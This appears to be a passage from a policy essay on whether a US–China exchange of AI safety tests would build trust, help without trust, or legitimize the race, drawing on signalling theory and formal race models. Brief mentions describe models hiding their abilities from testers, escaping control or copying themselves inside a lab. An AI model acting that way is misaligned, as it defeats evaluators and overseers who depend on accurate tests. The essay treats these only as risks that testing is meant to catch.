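CSET considers such signals valuable where trust is low. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are less hopeful about most of them. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. That is harder than showing good faith in a testing exchange, but a rival would want to know something close to this before agreeing to stop.

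They consider sunk and installment costs poorly suited to signaling restraint. An aggressive state gains more from looking harmless than a restrained one does, because it plans to exploit the trust later, so it will accept costs at least as high. Both kinds of state would want a testing laboratory anyway to keep their own models under control, so building one would not show which kind a state is.

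Tied hands are somewhat better, since breaking a promise can bring punishment. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments might, but a state that AI had made overwhelmingly powerful might no longer care. A public promise to block any model that fails a shared test is probably most credible while the two sides are closely matched and each still needs the other's cooperation.

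Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising because the penalty does not depend on anyone's outrage. A state could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its commitment. But it is difficult to make the deposit large enough. If winning the AI race would bring enormous wealth and power, an exploitative government might treat the lost deposit as a minor expense.

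All four methods share another weakness, which Patell and Guest call the *type shift* problem. In signaling models, a state's character usually stays the same, but in practice leaders change, and the same leader may want different things after gaining a decisive advantage. The United States could spend heavily to prove its sincerity in 2026 and elect an exploitative government in 2028. Patell and Guest see regular diplomacy as a partial remedy because it lets each side keep checking on the other, although they class private assurances as cheap talk. They also think reassurance becomes easier if rivals doubt that AI could give one country such an advantage.

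Quek's experiments suggest that modest costs may not make a threat any more credible. He told 1,707 American adults about a country that had threatened war over territory, and asked them to rate from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. Depending on the version, the threat's cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale.

With sunk costs, the average credibility rating was 3.42 for a threat with no cost, 2.99 for one with a low cost and 4.27 for one with a high cost. The drop from 3.42 to 2.99 could be due to chance, but adding a low cost certainly did not raise the rating. Tied-hands and installment costs followed the same pattern. With reducible costs, even a low-cost threat was more credible than one with no cost, and the ratings rose from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

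People may judge reassurances differently from threats, and these respondents had nothing at stake. But if officials react as they did, a government that shares something of slight value may get no more credit than one that makes a speech. If it can make only a small sacrifice, it may do better to choose one it can recover by keeping its word.

### The sceptics in Washington and Beijing

Many people on both sides already assume the other is exploitative. As an American example, Patell and Guest cite Hendrycks and Khoja, who argued in 2025 that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. If they are right, even an honest exchange of tests would not address the main fear.

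President Trump's objection is more about competition. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he has warned that efforts to regulate AI would help China, and has repeatedly said that the country leading in the technology "wins". His objection has little to do with signals, but it makes sense only if China would keep developing AI while the United States held back.

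American agencies have also given reasons to doubt China's good faith. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September three agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of campaigns to copy American models through their outputs. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but Beijing called the accusation groundless. Less than two weeks later, senior officials from the two countries met and agreed to continue talking about AI safety. An American sceptic would say that an exploitative power would do exactly this, taking what it can while discussing safety politely.

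Chinese sceptics can make a similar argument about the United States. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that slowing it globally would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt AI governance. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said it was full of measures to contain China.

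The theory of cheap talk makes this suspicion understandable. A sincere America might propose a slowdown because it feared the technology. An exploitative America might propose one to keep its lead, and it would be especially likely to combine the proposal with chip restrictions. Beijing therefore can't tell much from the proposal alone. It should be even more cautious about treating Amodei's essay as evidence of the American government's intentions, since he runs a private company and the president has opposed stronger regulation. (Statements by the foreign ministry are also cheap talk, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately believe.)

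Some observers doubt that talks will change the competition even if both sides take part in good faith. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks a proposed system of AI incident alerts is well within reach as a confidence-building measure. But he expects little to change in the race, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

### What talk can still do

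The best reply to the sceptics is that talk makes real people cooperate more than it should in theory. Psychologists and economists have often studied *social dilemmas*, games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to cooperate should be worthless in these games, because the player who makes it still gains by breaking it. Yet players cooperate much more when they can talk first.

David Sally's review of this research, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), found that communication raised the rate of cooperation by about 40 percentage points on average. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of 45 estimates found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average player who could talk would cooperate more than roughly 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face talk and 0.46 for written messages.

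Farrell and Rabin's explanation, which matters for AI, is that talk may succeed in the laboratory because most of the players are people it can help. Many people playing for moderate stakes seem to want to cooperate if the other player does, whatever the official payoffs, which makes them sincere in the sense used here. They also seem to lie less than ruthlessly self-interested players would.

Cheap talk can help because two sincere players still have to coordinate. Farrell and Rabin describe two hunters who would both do best by hunting a stag together, although each can catch rabbits alone. A promise to hunt the stag is *self-committing*, meaning that if the other hunter believes it, the one who made it will want to keep it. The economist Robert Aumann objected that the promise isn't *self-signaling*, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would make it too, since more rabbits are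 left for him if the other goes after the stag. Farrell and Rabin take this objection seriously but suspect that talking would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal.

Two sincere powers could be in the same position. Suppose each thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the other is sincere, but only a 0.5 chance that a sincere rival, also nervous, will hold back. The chance of the rival holding back is then 0.35, so both race. Now suppose their leaders jointly announce a pause, and each can count on a sincere rival to go through with it. The chance rises to 0.7, above the 0.5 that restraint requires, so both hold back. The announcement was useful even though neither learned anything about the other's sincerity, because each now knows what the other will do if it is sincere.

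Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried, that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and could create political space just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. An exchange of tests would give them regular occasions to do so.

Words can also become costly because of how other people react to them. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* (2012) presents a model in which leaders can reveal their intentions just by saying they will cooperate, if businesses make sufficiently expensive changes in expectation of that cooperation. If an American president announced a pause and investors started selling shares in chip companies, the announcement would no longer be cheap talk. A promise to exchange testing manuals would be unlikely to cause such a reaction.

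The reply fails when trust is too low. If the probability that the rival is sincere is 0.3, a joint announcement can raise the chance of restraint to 0.3 at most, and a sincere power should still race. Coordination is then no longer the main problem, and more talk will not help unless someone takes a step that an exploitative power would avoid. Even where trust is higher, a partial conflict of interest limits what talk can achieve. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) modeled companies deciding whether to enter the same market and found that even a small conflict prevented complete coordination. American and Chinese negotiators who both wanted a pause could still fail to agree on when it should begin, because whichever side was ahead then would keep its lead.

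The laboratory results are also hard to apply to an exchange of tests because the players who talked also made the decisions. American and Chinese scientists might come to trust each other after a week together, but presidents, party leaders and company executives who had not been in the room would decide whether to hold back a model. They would probably read a written summary of the exchange, and in the experiments written messages had less than half the effect of conversation, even on the people who exchanged them.

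## The case that it is useful without trust

Some think an exchange of tests can be worthwhile even if it never changes one government's view of the other's intentions. Optimists and sceptics, by contrast, both judge the exchange by whether it should change that view. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls trust between the two superpowers unrealistic and unnecessary.

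### Safety in parallel

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country keeps developing AI and tries to make it safer without waiting for the other, because it believes its own security requires both. China would test whether a model can design a new pathogen, whatever the United States was doing, because an epidemic could kill people in China. Each country would make the most important decisions internally, and Sheehan treats binding agreements between them as a bonus.

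Talks would still help in two ways. They could make each country better at safety work, which matters to the other because an AI catastrophe could cross borders. They could also show each side what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will tend to assume that it has none and is racing recklessly. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) similarly wants enough visibility to stop suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration. But she also thinks American AI companies face the fiercest pressure from one another. If so, a clearer view of China would remove an excuse for racing, but competition among those companies would still drive much of it.

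Sheehan expects that each country could learn from the other. Research on the safety of frontier models is more established in the United States, but China has four years' experience of regulating AI, including requiring developers to register and test their models. He wants Washington to learn from the mechanisms behind China's rules without copying rules that conflict with free speech.

Since safety techniques can also make a model more capable, Sheehan would weigh one effect against the other. For example, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If "25% safer" means removing a quarter of the remaining risk, ten such independent techniques would remove about 94% of the risk and make the model about 22% more capable. That still looks worthwhile, though a government with a narrow lead might worry more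 about the gain in capability.

Where the details are too risky to share, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss general approaches to testing. Singer (2026) wants firmer limits, arguing in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that neither country should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology.

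Sheehan also warns against loosening American export controls on chips in return for more safety work from China. If Chinese officials will offer that work only on those terms, he would walk away, because making AI safe takes sustained effort that a country won't keep up as a half-hearted concession. A trade would also make the talks less informative, because American officials would have to wonder whether China was voicing concern about AI just to get better chips.

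### Why technical talk is hard to fake

The American political scientist Robert Jervis drew a distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) that helps explain how two sides that don't trust each other could still learn much by listening to each other. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote his definitions in a set of tributes that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

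A *signal*, in Jervis's sense, is a statement or action whose meaning depends on an understanding between the parties. An *index* is itself some evidence, because observers believe it is inseparable from the actor's abilities or intentions. Saying that you speak Mandarin is a signal, while discussing tax law in Mandarin for an hour is an index.

Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* that indices are too difficult, or too much a part of the actor, to fake. An index can therefore be convincing even when it takes the actor little effort. For example, a fluent speaker can easily talk about tax law for an hour, but someone who doesn't know the language can't.

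A detailed conversation about testing could work the same way. Suppose a Chinese official says that her government takes the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. Her American counterpart can't simply believe her, but he can ask how her testers distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is hiding its ability. He can also ask what happened when they gave the model ten times the budget, and which tests proved useless. Someone working from a briefing note would soon run out of answers. China could prepare its delegates to answer well by having them run the tests for a year, but that would make them competent testers.

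Some invented numbers show how much this could reveal. Say Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that China has a serious testing programme. If China has one, its experts will answer well 90% of the time, and if not, 15% of the time. After good answers, the chance that the programme is serious rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.86.

Washington's estimate that China is a *sincere* power should hardly change, since an exploitative power's experts might answer just as well.

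Sheehan likewise says dialogue builds confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology and its risks, but not in its intentions. He thinks that knowing what a rival understands, combined with a clear view of its interests, helps to predict what it might do, though understanding doesn't guarantee action. A government that knows a model could escape its control has a selfish reason to prevent that, and a rival can count on this reason without thinking well of the government.

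The method fails when the wrong people attend. Singer writes that at the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The Americans could have learned something about China's priorities from that delegation, but very little about its tests.

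Even the right people can give a misleading picture of how a country's companies test their models. Snyder notes that Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices, and a government can do this by choosing whom to send. If China sent brilliant scientists from a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, that would show that it has brilliant testers, but not that a company in Hangzhou lets such people test its models before release. Chinese officials should be just as careful about judging American companies by the government experts they meet.

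### Intelligence and a habit of talking

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She sees dialogue as a form of self-preservation because it lets the United States see where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and where it has succeeded or failed. Without that contact, she asked, how could Americans understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it"?

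This argument holds even if China is an exploitative power, since a country has at least as much reason to study a hostile rival as a friendly one. China could say the same about the United States, so the talks would benefit both only if each gained more from what it learned than it lost from what it revealed. That is plausible for a shared danger, such as a model that escapes control, but much less plausible for weaknesses in their cyber defences.

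Talks may also help in a future crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, calls for Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) sets out how a regular dialogue might work. Officials would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, establish procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards.

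If an AI agent running on Chinese servers broke into an American hospital's network, Washington would have to decide quickly whether this was an attack, a crime or an agent that had gone astray. A message that the agent was "not under control" would help only if both sides already knew what the phrase covered. Kimmel points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that "secure and controllable" can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's technology from foreigners. Comparing tests would expose such differences, because testers have to decide exactly what counts as a failure.

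Godek and Elmgren model their dialogue partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find the talks useful, a list of conditions that does not include trust.

But political disputes can interrupt regular talks just when the two sides need them. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The maritime meetings were among those it cancelled. Regular talks on AI might therefore help with an accident during a calm period but be suspended during a confrontation over Taiwan, when an accident would be most dangerous.

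### When knowing more makes things worse

A rival with competent safety experts may still race. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) cites an analysis by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks Beijing's AI priorities come mainly from the risk of falling further behind the United States, and less from the danger of terrorists or criminals misusing powerful models. If he is right, China's leaders would still put catching up first even if their experts fully understood that danger.

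It is also hard to predict how a government will react to what it learns. Suppose American officials return from a week of talks convinced that Chinese testing is excellent. They may relax a little, because a dangerous Chinese model is less likely to go unnoticed. Or they may decide that China is closer behind than they had thought, since testers develop their skills on powerful models, and urge American companies to hurry. Learning that Chinese testing is poor could have equally mixed effects. It might persuade Washington to offer help, or to make sure that such a careless country doesn't get there first. (Some formal models of AI races also suggest that knowing more about a rival can make both sides less careful.)

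Historical research suggests that much would depend on who was judging the evidence. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) draws on more than 30,000 documents to examine how American officials judged Soviet intentions under Carter and Reagan, and how British officials judged those of Nazi Germany. The cases fitted her theory that leaders and intelligence agencies pay attention to different evidence. Leaders give great weight to vivid impressions, especially from meeting their opponents, and are reluctant to use dry material such as military manuals, even when it is reliable. Hawks tend to dismiss even reassurances that require sacrifice as a trick or as self-interest. Intelligence agencies concentrate on the adversary's weapons.

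A testing manual is dry evidence, so a president may well ignore it. Intelligence analysts would probably read it closely, but as evidence of what China's models can do. Yarhi-Milo studied judgments about intentions, and Sheehan asks only for judgments about competence, but governments may not separate the two. Sheehan designed the exchange to show that China understands the risks, but analysts could report it to the White House as a sign that China is catching up.

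Gathering information could also damage the exchange. Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities appeared in a newspaper that Chinese officials can read. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Delegates who expect the other side to search their answers for weaknesses will say less. The conversation then loses the detail that made it hard to fake, and each side may take the other's caution as a sign that it is hiding something.

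This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the talks to provide both safety and intelligence. The most promising solution is again to start with the systems that monitor AI agents, where a frank answer reveals little. Another of Jervis's ideas supports starting there. In Snyder's summary, he argues that rivals can more easily avoid an arms race when defence has the advantage, especially if they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A method for monitoring AI agents looks fairly defensive, unlike a good test of whether a model can break into a bank.

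Kimmel's survey suggests that even this modest programme might be hard. He asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate 12 topics for an official dialogue. Both groups generally thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Kimmel drew most of this small sample from his own contacts, so the exact scores mean little, but the former officials were less hopeful than the other group about nearly every topic.

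### What it concedes

Sheehan agrees with the sceptics that taking part proves nothing about intentions. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on the issue in the Biden administration, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unenthusiastic at first about discussing AI safety at leaders' meetings, then gradually realized that there was no major downside. An exploitative power would also agree to talks with no major downside. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the two governments' planned dialogue would not restrain either country's AI development and has no means of verification or enforcement. She thinks it could still give each rival a clearer view of the other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

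This argument gives less support to the optimists. Sheehan accepts that small technical exchanges are worth starting now and hopes they will lay a more solid foundation, but he does not explain how two governments would get from understanding each other's tests to holding back together. If each still expects the other to cheat, competence at testing can't get them there unless the tests also make both governments fear the race itself.

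Sheehan concedes most to those who think cooperation on testing makes the race look respectable, because the race can continue while each country works on safety in parallel. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) accept that neither country is ready to slow down. Sheehan admits that his approach might well prove insufficient and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. By that point, their officials might have spent years comparing tests without ever practising restraint.

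## The case that it legitimizes the race

Years of comparing tests could do harm as well as waste time, even if both governments were sincere and the tests were good. The exchange has a *legitimizing effect* if it makes both governments look responsible enough to escape pressure to slow down, or persuades them that they can safely hurry. In that case, a successful exchange may do more damage than a failed one.

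The people most likely to worry that shared testing legitimizes the race want a pause in AI development or a treaty against superintelligence. One of the bluntest attacks on safety testing is *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an employee of ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence. The essay is about companies and the organizations that test their models, so applying it to governments takes some care.

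### Saying that the danger is under control

The essay criticizes groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the British institute, which test new models and publish their findings. It argues that these groups depend on AI companies for access and "de facto help with their PR." Critics often call this *safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, meaning that a company uses safety work to make a dangerous business look responsible. A company can truthfully announce that outside experts examined its model, and the public may relax even though the company never promised to act on what they found.

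If the United States and China exchanged safety tests, a president facing calls to slow AI development could truthfully reply that experts from both countries already meet every few months to compare results. That might calm people, much as the 1963 test ban calmed fears of fallout by moving nuclear explosions underground.

Accurate test results can mislead people too. A commenter on the essay pointed out that someone who knows little about AI may hear "this model can't cause that catastrophe yet" and stop worrying, then later wish someone had alarmed them sooner. The commenter admitted that this is a poor basis for deciding what to tell people, and it is hard to see how a government could justify hiding good news from its citizens for that reason.

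This kind of reassurance works only if people hear about the exchange. Technical meetings that are too obscure to change a Chinese general's mind probably won't calm American voters either, unless leaders publicize them.

### Asking for tests instead of a slowdown

The ControlAI essay also argues that testing takes the place of stronger demands. It argues that tests make sense only where the law stops companies from releasing dangerous models, and that enthusiasm for testing draws effort away from passing such laws. Its author knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to block or postpone a model. Anthropic did keep Mythos Preview from public release in 2026, but that was the company's own decision. Companies can easily accept testing because it doesn't require any of them to stop today.

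Much of the argument is about the burden of proof. The essay argues that because leading experts disagree about whether AI research could kill everyone, developers should have to prove that it won't. With testing, by contrast, development usually continues until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

With the same shared tests, two governments could agree either to keep building unless a test found a danger, or to build nothing more powerful until the tests had ruled one out. Only the second agreement would slow anyone down by default. If they share tests without agreeing on a rule, the present default remains, and both countries keep building.

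Several readers of the essay replied that testing helps make regulation possible. Legislators find it easier to require tests that already exist, and one commenter credited evaluators with helping to pass laws such as the European Union's AI Act. He compared this to American drug regulation. In 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, the government made manufacturers prove their drugs were safe and effective, which it could do partly because it could build on earlier laws. By analogy, two countries that already shared tests could respond faster to an AI accident than two that had to invent them in a crisis.

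PauseAI wants a halt to AI development, but its *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* argues that common benchmarks and red lines across countries would be an important step towards a global treaty. PauseAI would use tests to decide when to stop. It does not think that testing before release is enough, since a model could copy itself or build a more powerful successor while still inside the laboratory.

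Others want a commitment that applies even if no model has failed a test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization, published a draft international agreement against superintelligence in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* says that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. For someone who believes this, good test scores on today's models are no reason to continue, and a testing exchange would be a terrible substitute for a treaty.

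Whether shared testing would take the place of a treaty depends on what else the governments discuss. Before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress wanted the two sides to share their worries about losing control of models and to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Both subjects fit on one agenda, but senior officials have little time, and a nervous diplomat may prefer not to spoil successful testing talks by raising a slowdown. If Gewirtz and Sheehan are right that neither country is ready to slow down, testing may have little to displace at the moment, though that could change after an accident.

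### Safer releases, and more of them

Even leaders who never use the exchange as an excuse might take more risks because it makes them feel safer, an effect called *risk compensation*. Drivers with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, and a government that trusts its tests may let companies release models faster.

Suppose that each new frontier model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident and that companies release four a year. The chance of at least one accident in a year is

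1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%.

Now suppose that shared testing catches some of the faults and cuts the risk per release to 1.5%. If companies still release four models a year, the yearly risk falls to 5.9%. But if everyone feels safer and the number of releases rises to six, it becomes

1 − 0.985⁶ = 8.7%,

which is worse than before the exchange. The break-even point is about 5.3 releases a year. When the risks are small, the yearly risk is roughly the number of releases times the risk of each, so a cut of one quarter in the risk per release leaves room for about a third more releases.

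Faster releases look worse in this invented example partly because it counts the risk by the year. If instead the world has to get through 20 dangerous releases before researchers learn to make such models reliably safe, the total risk is 33% at 2% per release and 26% at 1.5%, however quickly the releases come. In that case, better testing helps even if it speeds up the releases. Speed does harm if safety improves with time rather than with the number of models, because researchers need years to understand the systems and governments need years to prepare for them. People who want to slow AI down generally believe this.

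Companies could also respond by releasing riskier models rather than more models. Bucknall and colleagues, who do write about rival states, warn that developers can reuse safety advances to make a system more suitable for deployment. A reassuring test might lead a power company to give an AI agent control of equipment that engineers now operate.

### What the models say about sharing methods

Several economists and political scientists have built formal models of dangerous races. Some show what happens when a technology becomes safer, and these apply mostly to exchanging test *methods*, which help each side find and fix faults. Models in which each rival learns how advanced the other is apply to exchanging *results*.

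*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing to use a new technology first. Each state's knowledge grows by chance from level one to level three, where the technology becomes safe. Until then, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or (at level two) use a weaker version it understands better. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets something in between, depending on how hostile the two states are.

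In one example, losing the race is worth only −0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, neither state uses any version at first, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both states use the most powerful version they have, whether they are ahead or behind. Safety work that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes the race more dangerous, even though the technology itself is safer. Further cuts below 16% reduce the overall risk, because the states are already using the most powerful version they have and cannot switch to a riskier one. The example assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous stable way of playing, so the harm does not depend on unusually reckless rivals.

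*Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when rivals are not yet using the riskiest technologies. Its example is fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have held back from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade them that the weapons were safe enough to field. It might sometimes be better to delay sharing a safety advance until it removes much of the danger.

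But the model gives less support to withholding safety methods from a bitter enemy. When losing would do a state great harm, states will already be using dangerous versions of the technology, so making them safer is more likely to help. The effect is therefore less worrying if Washington and Beijing will race whatever the risk.

A test method also differs from the safety improvements in the model because it finds faults that a developer still has to fix. If a fault turns out to be unfixable, the test makes the technology look more dangerous, which in this model can lead both sides to hold back.

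The speed of safety research matters as well as the level of danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading company's AI gets ahead of it. The companies can race at full speed or *pace* themselves, moving no faster than safety research allows.

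In a simple case, a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate of 1 as its rival's improves, and safety research moves at half the top speed of development. Pacing is then possible only if the rate of disaster from getting ahead of safety is at least 0.5. Above 1, it no longer makes sense for both companies to race unconditionally. A one-time improvement that lowered the disaster rate from 0.6 to 0.4 would therefore make pacing impossible. But if the exchange also sped up safety research to nine-tenths of the top development speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. At a disaster rate of 0.4, pacing would then be stable and unconditional racing would not.

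When safety research is fast, a company loses little by waiting for it. So an exchange may encourage restraint if it teaches both countries to do better safety research, but haste if it only makes the next model a little safer.

### What the models say about sharing results

A government that sees its rival's test results learns how capable the rival's models are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

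In their model, each team has a random level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance that the winner causes a disaster is 1 minus its precautions, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The teams' hostility also runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

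The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas. In the first two columns of results, a team's skill ranges from 0 to 1.5, so dropping all precautions can often make up for a lack of skill. In the last column, skill ranges from 0 to 4 and matters much more.

| What each team knows | Hostility 0.5, skill up to 1.5 | Hostility 1, skill up to 1.5 | Hostility 1, skill up to 4 |
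|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 50% | 8% |
| Both teams' skill | 30% | 52% | 23% |

If each team knows only its own skill, it cuts corners when it is weak. A disaster then requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak. If the teams can see each other's skill, even two strong teams cut corners when they are close in skill. With hostility at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.4 takes only 0.4 of the possible precautions, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

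In the first two columns, most of the added danger comes from a team learning its own skill, and also seeing the rival's skill changes the risk little. This applies to shared methods as well as shared results, because better ways of drawing out a model's abilities also help each country learn how strong its own models are. In the last column, though, seeing the rival's skill nearly triples the risk. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust needed for an agreement.

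The model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, and call a race more *decisive* when a small lead is more likely to bring victory. In one example with very hostile states, letting the states see each other's capabilities is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6. At that level, a state racing an equal rival would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of its possible precautions. If cutting corners helps more than that, secrecy is safer.

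Openness helps when a state wrongly thinks it is behind. In the late 1950s, the American air force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet information might have prevented that race. But openness can also start a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the two countries were closely matched, and it put a satellite into orbit four months later.

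The British institute's tests of open Chinese models suggest that the United States and China are also close on cyber tasks. Washington might learn little from official results on such models that it could not find out for itself. Results on secret models would reveal more and could therefore do more harm.

Falling behind may affect people more than danger does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants, had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and varied the maximum risk they faced. As the title states, falling behind drove unsafe development. If officials behave similarly, sharing a test result that shows one country trailing could do more harm than sharing a test method that makes everyone feel a little safer.

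Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its precautions only once, but openness may help rivals hold back when they can watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder if companies can hide their newest models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing can survive a short delay in detecting cheating but not a long one.

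Openness can still do harm if it lets each side wait for the other to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study companies that cannot restart once they stop and that worry their rival may be too irrational ever to stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they might both stop at once, but faster detection can tempt each to keep going until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is very fast.

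All of these models leave out the main purpose of a safety test. They assume that developers already know how dangerous their choices are, but developers often find this out by testing. If a test showed that a rival's AI system had escaped its controls, a government would learn both how capable the rival was and how dangerous the technology was, and those two lessons could push the government in opposite directions.

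### Would the race slow down without the exchange?

Defenders of shared testing reply that governments do not need the legitimacy it provides to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes rivals who race however terrible the shared catastrophe would be, because the advantage of finishing first is so great. A country that holds back would still suffer if its rival caused a disaster, so fear of disaster may not make it wait. If the real race works this way, reassuring test results cannot speed it up much, because fear was not slowing it down.

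Refusing to share tests might leave the race just as fast and more dangerous. In the earlier example, the exchange caused releases to rise from four a year to six. If competition would have caused that rise anyway, the yearly risk would be 11.4% without shared testing and 8.7% with it. The critics therefore need to show that the exchange causes enough of the extra releases to outweigh the improvement in safety.

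A more hopeful reply is that shared tests could provide the evidence for a halt. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes this for companies. When a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses some work and tells the other developers, who then pause related work while researchers study the danger and put precautions in place. Two governments that already trusted the same test could adopt a similar rule and would have less reason to argue over whether an alarming result was real.

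However, these replies conflict. If fear of disaster has no effect on the race, alarming test results will not stop it, and reassuring ones will not speed it up. If fear does have an effect, the results could slow the race or speed it up, depending largely on what the tests find and whether anyone publishes the bad news. Governments will probably be more eager to announce that a model passed than that it failed.

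Rival powers could reduce the danger by sharing safety knowledge only in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, take as a precedent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries with nuclear weapons offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build weapons. A similar bargain for AI would address the complaint that shared testing doesn't require anyone to stop. But it would be much harder to negotiate than a meeting of technical experts, and Sheehan's warning about half-hearted concessions would apply.

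### How to recognize a legitimizing effect

If a president cited the exchange in a speech as a reason not to slow down, that would show that leaders use it as an excuse, but they might have found another excuse without it. To test whether the excuse works, researchers could tell half of a large random sample that American and Chinese experts compare safety tests, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone whether governments should slow AI development. Lower support in the first group would be evidence that the exchange legitimizes the race to the public. Researchers could repeat the experiment with legislative staff, who have more influence over policy.

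Researchers could check whether testing displaces stronger demands by comparing what officials and campaigners asked for before and after the exchange began. It would be a bad sign if negotiators dropped a proposal to limit development and cited the testing talks as the reason. The proposal's absence would be only weak evidence of displacement if it had no support before the exchange.

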